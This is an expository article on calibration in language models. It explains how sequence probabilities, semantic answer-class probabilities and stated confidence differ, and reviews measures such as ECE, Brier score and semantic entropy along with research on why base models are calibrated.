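# Calibration of sequence probabilities and calibration of beliefs about claims in language models

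## Probabilities of text, confidence in claims, and what calibration means

A language model is a statistical model of text that assigns a probability to each word that could come next, given the words so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any string the model could write. Millions of people ask questions of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models.

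An answer from a language model can have two different probabilities attached to it, the probability of those exact words and the probability that what they claim is true. Roughly, either is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn against substituting one for the other, because a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated statements of confidence, or the reverse.

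### From a prompt to the probability of a string

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The software draws a token from these probabilities or takes the most probable one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next position. Each new set of probabilities depends on the prompt and all the tokens added since.

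The sequence probability of a string is the product of these factors. For a string of three tokens a, b and c:

p(abc | prompt) = p(a | prompt) × p(b | prompt, a) × p(c | prompt, a, b)

Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and the model writes "It's Paris" in three tokens, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The sequence probability is their product, 0.162. Strictly, the product should also include the probability that the text stops there. Software usually adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which is why log-probabilities, or logprobs, appear in the literature. Raising e to the power of the sum gives the probability back.

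A sequence probability is a product of token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as an answer gets longer. Even if every token has probability 0.9, a thirty-token answer has a sequence probability of only about 4%. Researchers often correct for this with the length-normalized probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It is 0.9 for the thirty-token answer and about 0.54 for "It's Paris". This makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but the result is an average of how predictable the tokens were, not the probability of any particular event.

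Developers build these models in two stages. They first train a network on a very large body of text to put high probability on the token that actually comes next. This produces a base model, which continues text and may well continue a question with more questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on example answers, or have it produce answers and adjust it towards those that earn a high reward. The assistant still assigns probabilities to next tokens, but post-training changes their values. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that earlier work found base models to be well calibrated and post-training to harm that calibration. Part of the problem is that assistants often open with "Certainly" or "Sure", and the probability of such a word is a poor guide to whether the answer after it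 is right.

### Calibration and its measures

The usual definition comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. If a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, then 80 of them should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as a condition on every confidence level p between 0 and 1:

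P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p

Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions. A single answer given with 80% confidence is right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that the 80% was mistaken. Calibration is also separate from accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer image classifier of an older design with a 110-layer one on the same task. The deeper network classified more images correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the five-layer network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

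To check calibration in practice, one sorts predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and works out the accuracy in each. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

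Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 24 of them are right. Accuracy in the first group is 0.75, which is 0.15 below the model's confidence. Accuracy in the second group is 0.6, which matches its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the group's share of the answers, so it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

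ECE has well-known flaws. The most obvious is that a model can get a perfect score of zero even if its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The example model is right 69 times in 100. If it had assigned a confidence of 0.69 to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

The Brier score is harder to game in this way. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better and a model that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model gives it p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The model's report doesn't affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so the model gets the best expected score by reporting the true chance. Statisticians call a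 score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and its standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the ranking matters, so raising every confidence by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged. The example model's answers form 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 of them and ties in 1,059, which makes the AUROC about 0.58.

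| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as in the example | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 for every answer | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 and 0.6, each group's true accuracy | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |

Assigning every answer a confidence of 0.69 gives a better Brier score than the original confidences, even though it carries no information about individual answers. The model's overconfidence in the larger group worsened its score more than its modest ability to rank answers improved it. Correcting the overconfidence while keeping the ranking gives the best score of the three.

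Current models can also be accurate without being well calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models for their confidence and scored the replies with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a calibrated guesser would have.

### Wordings and claims

All these measures take a confidence as given. For an image classifier, the choice of confidence is obvious because "cat" is one category with one probability. A language model has no such list of categories. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out that the log-probabilities of a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 base model, express uncertainty over "ways of expressing a claim". If a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability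 even when the claim is well established. In contrast, a person who says that a vaccine will likely work is expressing confidence about the vaccine, not about the string "vaccine".

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing for a patient. A model might give the two phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt with the same information. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for the urgent reading is 0.60 both times. Anyone who took the top phrase's probability as the model's confidence would report 45% in the first case and 40% in the second, but those figures measure the probability of a particular wording rather than of the shared meaning.

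One fix is to add up the probabilities of a claim's paraphrases. Lin and colleagues say this is sometimes feasible, but a complex claim has a vast number of paraphrases, and it is unclear which phrasings count. Even a perfect sum could understate a model's confidence when a question has many right answers, as some in their arithmetic tests did. One such question was to name any prime number below 208. A model might spread its probability over dozens of primes, giving none of them more than a few percent, and yet be nearly certain to name a prime. Adding up paraphrases would not help here, because the primes are different answers, all of them correct.

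The results are consistent with this. On the questions with several right answers, the normalized log-probability of GPT-3's own answer was far too low, and its mean squared error (the Brier score) was 0.374, worse than a constant guess of 50%. On multiplication and division questions with a single right answer, the error was 0.104. Difficulty partly explains this difference, because GPT-3 got most of the multiplication and division questions wrong, and low probabilities are appropriate for wrong answers. But difficulty does not explain why the probabilities were too low on the questions that GPT-3 mostly got right.

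The probability a model gives to a text and its confidence in a claim nearly coincide in multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where each answer is a single token such as "B" and no probability is lost to other wordings. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's models in this format in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, and found that the largest were well calibrated across a wide range of tests. The researchers would not have expected this if the models had not seen the options first, because the probability would then be split between answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". But a probability over letters still only compares the options on offer. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which requires judging whether any of the others is right, both accuracy and calibration fell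 markedly.

Outside multiple choice, researchers have three main routes to a number, which *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) sets side by side:

- They can compute the probability of the string, which describes one wording of one answer.
- They can sample many answers to the same question and count how many agree in meaning, which describes an answer in all its wordings; the share of the most common answer is the semantic confidence.
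- They can ask the model, either for a confidence in words or digits (stated confidence) or for a verdict on a proposed answer, reading off the probability of "True" (P(True)), and here the object is the claim.

*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* favours probability-based measures because they read the model's learned distribution directly and do not depend on its ability to report its own uncertainty. That is a real advantage, but the distribution is over text, so these measures capture something other than confidence in the claim. Asking the model how confident it is does address the claim, but the reply is also generated text, and as Dixon notes, a printed "70%" may reflect rounding or habits of following instructions.

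Labels in the literature do not always distinguish a model's stated confidence from the probability of its answer's wording. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a measure called "token probability", but the tokens are digits with which the model rates its own confidence. Each digit d stands for a band of confidence with midpoint d/10 + 0.05, and the measure averages the midpoints, weighted by the digits' probabilities. If the digit 8 has probability 0.7 and the digit 5 has probability 0.3, the result is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.76. This gives a finer reading of the stated confidence but does not measure how probable the answer's wording is.

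### What a reader of the answer can see

People who read a model's answer normally see none of these numbers and judge the answer from its tone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared how well readers and models could tell right answers from wrong ones. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured the models' own confidence using the probabilities of the lettered options on multiple-choice questions and P(True) on short trivia questions. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing, and on the multiple-choice questions participants generally overestimated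 the models' accuracy.

The researchers had chosen questions to cover all levels of model confidence, so the exact size of the gap depends on that selection. Its direction is hard to dismiss, since people and models faced the same questions. In a second experiment that varied the explanations, longer ones made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Wording that matched the model's confidence ("I am not sure" when it was low) narrowed the gap, so participants could use these cues when the text contained them.

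Developers cannot always get these probabilities either. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed log-probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. Access can be worse for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI reasoning models it hosts lists log-probabilities as unsupported, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes a similar error message for models in the GPT-5 series. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the companies' technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results for each family but no measurement of calibration for any.

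## Adding up the different wordings of one answer

A base model asked "What is the capital of France?" might give its possible replies the probabilities below. The numbers are illustrative, and "It's Paris" has about the same probability as in the earlier example (0.16).

| Reply | Tokens | Sequence probability | Length-normalized probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| "It's Paris" | 3 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
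| "The capital is Paris" | 4 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| "Lyon" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All other replies | | 0.20 | |

If none of the other replies names Paris, the model names Paris 70% of the time, but its most probable single reply has a probability of only 0.34. A second model that always answered in one word could put the full 0.70 on "Paris". Its top sequence probability would be about twice the first model's, even though the two models name Paris equally often and differ only in style.

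### How wordings compete

The probabilities of all possible strings add up to one, so probability that goes to one wording is unavailable to the others. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem and showed that it can change which answer ranks highest. One of their examples is a question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, with options including "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed, and leave little for the rarer phrase "whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when the correct option is written as "U.S. of A."

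They corrected for this by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral stub such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the largest GPT-3 model scored 33.2% when the researchers picked the most probable option and 58.0% with the correction. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the right continuation of a passage, the correction lowered the score from 57.6% to 53.5%. The method is useful for ranking options on some tasks, but the ratio can exceed 1, so it can't be used as a confidence.

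How much competition between wordings can distort the result depends on how much probability falls outside the listed options. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) turned this into a bound in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. This also limits the error in the confidence, because the total for "whirlpool bath" and its synonyms must be between 0.55 and 0.65.

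Wiegreffe and colleagues then listed the options in the prompt and added two worked examples. For instruction-tuned models, competition could then have changed the prediction on at most 5% of questions in each of three datasets. This fits the good calibration that Kadavath and colleagues found with lettered options. But concentrating probability on the listed options did not always improve accuracy, and for some base models accuracy fell substantially, so competition was not the only cause of their wrong choices. This approach also doesn't carry over to open questions, which have no options to list.

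The same problem exists for a single string, though it is much smaller than the problem of alternative wordings. A model could write "Paris" as one token or as "Par" followed by "is", and the probability of the string is the sum over all such splits. Software normally scores only the standard split, so string probabilities can add up to less than 1, according to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025). In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023), Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues estimated the full sums and found that the log-likelihood changed by no more than 0.5% in most cases, though by more for text with long, complex words.

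### Length normalization

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) finds several length biases in measures of uncertainty, including the penalty on long answers. The geometric means in the last column of the table are the usual way to remove this penalty. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, used this length-normalized probability as the model's confidence in phrases and sentences. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data to answers, uses it to measure how strongly a model favours a given answer.

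A length-normalized probability cannot be the probability of an event. In the table, the three replies that name Paris have length-normalized probabilities of 0.34, 0.54 and 0.67, which add up to 1.55. The model gives only one reply at a time, so the replies are mutually exclusive and their actual probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

Padding an answer with predictable tokens also raises the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Suppose a model gives a one-token city name a probability of 0.4, so the name alone scores 0.4. If three tokens with probability 0.95 each come first, the score rises to (0.95³ × 0.4)^(1/4), or about 0.77, although the choice of city is just as uncertain.

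In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) write that length normalization has worked in practice but has "little theoretical justification". They interpret it as assuming that uncertainty does not depend on length. This is sometimes roughly true, but when a question calls for a short answer, a long one may really be less certain.

Length-normalized probabilities may still match accuracy on a particular dataset, but the match depends on the style of the answers. If the same model started to answer in full sentences, its scores would change even if it got the same questions right.

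### Answer classes and semantic confidence

A better repair is the one that Lin and colleagues considered, which is to add up the sequence probabilities of everything that counts as the same answer. It needs a function, B, that takes a question x and a reply z and returns an answer class such as "Paris". The probability of a class k is then the sum over its members:

P(k | x) = sum of p(z | x) over all replies z with B(x, z) = k

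In the example, the Paris class gets 0.34 + 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.70. Unlike the length-normalized numbers, the class totals are probabilities, because each reply belongs to exactly one class and the totals add up to 1.

Listing every reply in a class is impossible, but the share of samples that fall in the class estimates its total probability, because the model generates each string with its sequence probability. The largest share is the semantic confidence. If the true probability is 0.70, the standard error of the estimate is about 14 percentage points with 10 samples and 6 with 50.

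The samples have to come from the model's unaltered distribution. Software often divides the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax, and a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, two one-word answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would appear 84% and 16% of the time. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that fixed temperatures of this kind gave poorly calibrated class probabilities in three assistant models, and that choosing the temperature on a separate set of questions improved them.

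When few answers are sampled, the measured share of the winning class is too high on average, because the same samples are used to pick the winner and to measure its share. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show this in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. If a model's answers split evenly between two classes, one class will usually be ahead in the sample by luck. The leading class's expected share is 0.62 with 10 samples and 0.56 with 50, although its true share is 0.50. Wang and colleagues instead choose the class with one batch of samples and measure its share in another. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen class, although that class is sometimes the true runner-up. On easy questions, where one class is far ahead, the two methods give almost the same number.

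The idea of grouping answers by meaning became prominent with semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They sampled several answers to a question and put two answers in the same class if each implied the other in the context of the question. A small language model trained to recognize such implications made the decisions. They then added up the probabilities in each class and computed the entropy, a measure of spread:

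semantic entropy = −(sum over classes of P(class) × log P(class))

"Semantic Uncertainty" gives an example in which "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy of the three strings is 0.94. Counting the two Paris strings as one answer with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33, which is called the semantic entropy. On open-ended questions, semantic entropy was a better predictor of whether the model's answers were correct than the entropy of the strings.

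Semantic entropy measures how spread out a model's answers are, but it does not give a probability for any one answer, so it cannot be checked against accuracy the way a confidence can. Lamb and colleagues note that researchers studying these methods mostly measured discrimination and neglected calibration.

Researchers have also not settled on how to turn a set of samples into class probabilities. Lamb and colleagues compare seven methods and find that none is best in every case. One method sums the length-normalized probabilities of the samples in each class, then rescales the totals to sum to 1. Suppose four samples contain each reply in the table once. The Paris class has three of the four samples, a share of 0.75, but length-normalized weights give it 1.55 / 1.65, or 0.94. Weighting this way counts probability twice, because likely replies already appear more often in the sample, and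 it brings back the sensitivity to padding. For studying calibration, the plain share has the advantage of estimating a definite quantity.

Small samples also miss rare classes. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that both the probability-weighted and the share-based versions of semantic entropy are too low for this reason. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses a correction from ecology, where it helps estimate the number of unseen species. If n samples contain k classes, of which f appear only once, the estimated number of classes is k × n / (n − f). For example, if ten samples contain four classes and two of those appear only once, the estimate is 4 × 10 / (10 − 2) = 5 classes.

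All of these methods depend on sorting the answers correctly. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that splitting one answer across two classes makes a model look less confident than it is, while merging different answers makes it look more confident. It also cites audits in which language models sorted short factual answers with about 94% accuracy and made most of their errors on long-winded refusals. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their cases by hand and found accuracies of 92.7% and 95.5% on two datasets. *Anchor and Check* (2026), which used a small model for the sorting, found that 8% of 200 merged pairs were clearly wrong. Errors of this size matter little for a rough comparison of models, but they could hide or create a calibration error of a few percentage points.

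Even a perfect sorting method groups answers by what they claim, not by whether they are true. If a model gives the same false answer every time, all the samples belong in one class, and the semantic confidence is 100% even though the answer is wrong. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) treats this grouping as correct. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether semantic confidence is calibrated. Whether the spread of a model's samples amounts to a degree of belief is a separate question.

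### Replies that do not fit into classes

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask how the function B should classify a hedged answer such as "probably heads". Putting it in the same class as "heads" discards the hedge, so a model that always replied "probably heads" would have a semantic confidence of 100%. If it has its own class, a model that gives both replies appears divided between two answers, even though it has named only one outcome.

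The boundaries of a class can also be unclear. "August 1990" implies "1990", but not the reverse, so a test of mutual implication puts them in different classes. A more lenient judge might accept that "1990" agrees with both "August 1990" and "May 1990", which would put all three dates in one class even though "August 1990" and "May 1990" contradict each other. Classes require that if one answer matches a second and the second matches a third, then the first matches the third, and ordinary judgements of agreement do not always have this property.

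Longer replies are a more serious problem. A model asked who George Orwell was may write a paragraph with a dozen facts. Two such paragraphs almost never agree on everything, so 50 samples could form 50 classes and give a semantic confidence of 2%, even if every paragraph had the same date of birth. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) argues that a single score for such a reply is impractical and does not capture which of its claims are right.

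The common solution is to break the reply into claims. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, GPT-3.5 extracts the claims and finds the passage each came from, and the length-normalized probability of that passage serves as the confidence in the claim. GPT-4 then checks each claim against Wikipedia. The confidence still measures how probable the wording is. It also depends on all the text before the passage, so a claim may receive high confidence only because an earlier sentence committed the model to it.

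*SeSE* (2025) describes a version of semantic entropy for long replies. A language model writes several questions that a given claim would answer, the original model answers them afresh, and the claim's uncertainty is the entropy over the classes of answers, averaged over the questions. This reduces the problem to short answers, but it requires many more samples, and the result depends on how the questions divide up the text. *IUQ* (2026) gives an example in which a model extracts the "claim" that a person "was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", which could be half right. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) notes that one reply may also merge claims that another splits, and concludes that an answer of several sentences has no stable probability. For now, class probabilities are a sound measure mainly for questions with short answers.

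### Why a base model's class probabilities might be calibrated

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that the probabilities base models give to answer classes often match their accuracy. There is no obvious reason to expect this, since base models are not explicitly trained on answer classes, and the paper proposes an explanation. The work was done by researchers at Apple and appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

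They begin with a definition of calibration that works for any way of sorting replies into classes. For each question x, let k* be the model's most probable class under the function B, and let c be its probability. Let y be the reference answer from the dataset. The model is B-confidence-calibrated if, for every value of c:

P(B(x, y) = k* | c) = c

So among all the questions on which the top class has a probability of 0.7, the reference answer should fall in that class 70% of the time. The definition depends on B, so a model might satisfy it for one way of sorting replies and not for another. It also concerns only the top class. Full calibration would require the probabilities of all the classes to be right together, a much stronger condition that Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect to hold in general.

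The next step connects calibration to the training loss. For a base model, the loss is the average of −log p(y | x), the negative log-probability of the text that actually occurs. Suppose that on all the questions where the model's top class has probability 0.70, that class is right only 60% of the time. One could improve the model by multiplying the probability of every reply in the top class by about 0.64 and rescaling so that everything adds up to 1. The top class would then have probability 0.60. The relative probabilities of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" would not change, so the only part of the loss to change is the part that depends on the class. It would fall from 0.696 to 0.673:

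before: −0.6 × log 0.7 − 0.4 × log 0.3 = 0.696

after: −0.6 × log 0.6 − 0.4 × log 0.4 = 0.673

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated if and only if no reweighting of this kind lowers its expected loss. Each reweighting uses one factor per confidence level and applies it to all the replies in the top class. The proof uses the fact that scaling up the top class at a given confidence level initially changes the loss at a rate equal to confidence minus accuracy. If the two differ, a small adjustment in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope of the loss is zero, and no adjustment can lower the loss because it is convex (bowl-shaped) in the size of the adjustment.

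They also prove an approximate version, in which a nearly calibrated model is one that reweighting can barely improve. For this loss, if the calibration gap is ε, reweighting can reduce the loss by at least 2ε². The ten-point gap in the example guarantees a reduction of at least 0.02, and the actual reduction is 0.023. A three-point gap would allow a reduction of only about 0.002, so training provides little pressure to correct small errors.

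The theorem applies to any model, however it was trained, and does not show that real models are calibrated. To argue that they are, the researchers also assume that pretraining leaves a base model with almost no improvements that would be easy for it to learn. This is much weaker than assuming that the model is the best possible predictor of text. An earlier theorem partly supports the assumption by showing that training a slightly larger network removes the improvements that a smaller network could express. But nobody has proved the assumption for real language models.

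It remains to show that the relevant reweightings are easy to learn, and here token-by-token generation is an obstacle. A model cannot directly lower the probability of the Paris class. It can only change the probability of the next token, and at the start of a reply it is not obvious which tokens will lead to Paris. The researchers therefore define an intermediate confidence, g, as the probability that the reply will end up in the top class given the tokens so far. If f is the factor for the top class, they prove that the reweighted model's next-token probabilities are proportional to:

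original probability × (1 + (f − 1) × g)

In the running example, f is 0.64. A reply that starts with "Paris" is certain to be in the Paris class, so g is 1 and the multiplier is 0.64. After "It", the model continues with "'s" with probability 0.6 and then "Paris" with probability 0.9, so g is 0.54 and the multiplier is about 0.81. After "Lyon", g is 0, so the multiplier is 1 and the token's probability stays the same before rescaling. If a network can compute g, it needs only a small extra calculation to do the reweighting. This result concerns what a network could represent and does not show that training would find the solution.

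Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that a base model will be calibrated over answer classes if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, before it writes the first token. For example, a model that would answer "Paris" in 70% of samples needs to predict that 70%, not whether "Paris" is correct. The conjecture simplifies the theorem in two ways. It considers the model's predictions only at the start of the reply, not at every later position, and it requires the model to predict the whole distribution over classes, not just the probability of the top one.

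| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration over classes is equivalent to having no loss-reducing reweighting | Proved, exactly and approximately |
| Pretraining removes improvements that are easy to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a related but weaker result |
| The reweightings are simple to carry out for a model that can compute its intermediate confidences | Proved for what a network can represent, not for what it learns |
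| A base model is calibrated if it can predict its own distribution of answers from the question | Conjectured, with support from experiments |

The argument also depends on the test questions resembling the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, because its reference answers differ systematically from what people tend to write.

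### The experiments on base models

The whole study comprises over 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and a few others, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. It covers base models and assistants. The questions came from four datasets:

- GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mostly of competition-level maths problems
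- TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions
- SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that its makers chose to be hard for OpenAI's models

The researchers used up to 10,000 questions per dataset. For each question, they showed the model five worked examples and drew 50 samples at a temperature of 1. Some prompts asked for a word or phrase, others for a full sentence, and some on the maths datasets for step-by-step reasoning. In the sentence prompts, they varied the phrasing of the examples so that the model would vary the wording of its answers. They extracted the final answers to most of the maths problems with simple text-matching rules. For the other questions, they used a separate language model to reduce each reply to a short core answer, so that "Seattle, Washington" became "Seattle". For the non-maths questions, they also used that model to determine which core answers agreed.

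Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or in a sentence. The sentence results are more informative because full sentences spread a model's probability over many wordings. This makes the probability of any single string a poor guide to confidence, but the total probability of all wordings of an answer still matched accuracy. Assistants and models that reasoned step by step were often miscalibrated, which is consistent with the theory.

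The researchers measured calibration with a variant of ECE that smooths over neighbouring confidence levels instead of using separate bins. With the smoothing width they chose, the score can understate a model's distance from perfect calibration by up to 0.05. They also used the same 50 samples to choose the top class and to measure its share, so the upward bias that Wang and colleagues describe applies on questions where the leading classes are close. Neither problem is large enough to account for the main result, but "well calibrated" here means within several percentage points.

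Calibration error had no visible link to accuracy among the base models that answered directly. The researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, since developers often do not publish how much data and computing power they used to train a model. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary widely on the questions it tends to get wrong.

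In earlier studies, Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with model size on multiple-choice questions, and Liu and colleagues found that larger models within a family had better-calibrated length-normalized probabilities on short answers. The studies used different models and prompts, so the comparison is loose. They also measured different quantities, and the calibration of one can improve with size while another is well calibrated even in small models.

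The theory also suggests why base language models should differ from the overconfident image classifier that Guo and colleagues studied. Developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises. People who train image classifiers care mainly about the number of errors, and often keep training after the loss on new images starts to rise. The resulting classifier may make fewer errors, but it has moved away from the low-loss state in which the theorem guarantees calibration.

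To test the conjecture more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues measured how easily a model could learn to predict its own answers. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. For each GSM8K question, they took the base model's 50 sampled answers, reduced them to final answers, and trained the added weights to produce those answers immediately, without the step-by-step reasoning the original model had used. On 2,000 held-out questions, they then measured how far the adapted model's distribution was from the original distribution of answers. This comparison requires no answer key and could in principle be used to predict whether a model is calibrated.

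The test covered five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, with three answer styles each. As the conjecture predicts, the models that learned to predict their own answers well also had low calibration error. However, the comparison includes only 15 cases, all from one model family and one dataset. Predictions were poor when the models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in sentences, so much of the correlation comes from the difference between reasoning and answering directly. Those two styles also differ in other ways, such as the length of the replies, and the test cannot rule out that one of those differences causes the poor calibration.

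## What an answer's probability should match, before and after post-training

Base models that answer directly are often well calibrated over answer classes, while many assistants are overconfident. Whether this overconfidence is a fault depends on what an answer's probability should match. Wagner and Abend distinguish three things it could match and argue that researchers often confuse them.

### Three targets for one coin

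An answer's probability could match how often people write that answer in a similar context. It could instead reflect which answer is best to give, in which case the best answer should get nearly all the probability. Or it could match the probability of the event that the answer describes.

Wagner and Abend illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and a model has to say how an unseen toss came out. If it says "heads" with probability s, its chance of being right is:

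0.7 × s + 0.3 × (1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4 × s

This grows with s, so the most accurate guesser always says heads and is right 70% of the time. A guesser who says heads 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09). But by the usual definition, the guesser who always says heads is worse calibrated, because it gives probability 1 to an answer that is right 70% of the time, while the other guesser gives heads its true probability of 70%.

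A listener who hears either guesser say "heads" can't tell from that answer that the chance of heads is 0.7, and would need many replies from the second guesser to estimate it. Only a report such as "the chance of heads is 0.7" gives the probability directly. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction, because the output is a probability instead of an outcome. Training for accuracy does not distort such a report, because the accurate answer is the true probability.

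Pretraining has a different optimum from training for accuracy. If the training text records tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives heads probability s = 0.7. A model that gave heads probability 1 would have an infinite expected loss, because it would give probability zero to tails, which come up 30% of the time.

The appropriate target can also change with the prompt. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often writers continue that way. If a prompt quotes the same words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the best answer is always "are", so its probability should be close to 1. Hu and Levy argued in 2023 that a perfect model would give the same probabilities in both cases. Wagner and Abend reply that the probabilities should differ, so a gap does not indicate a defect in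 the model.

### What people write and what is true

Even a perfect model of text would not give the probabilities of events, because people do not write about events in proportion to how often they happen. This mismatch is called reporting bias. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 finding by Paik and colleagues that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green. This is probably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow banana.

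For the coin, the frequency of "heads" in text equals the chance of heads if the writers saw the tosses and always reported them accurately. Writers who are guessing would need to estimate that chance correctly and guess heads at exactly that rate, even though they would be right more often if they always guessed heads. There is little reason to expect this.

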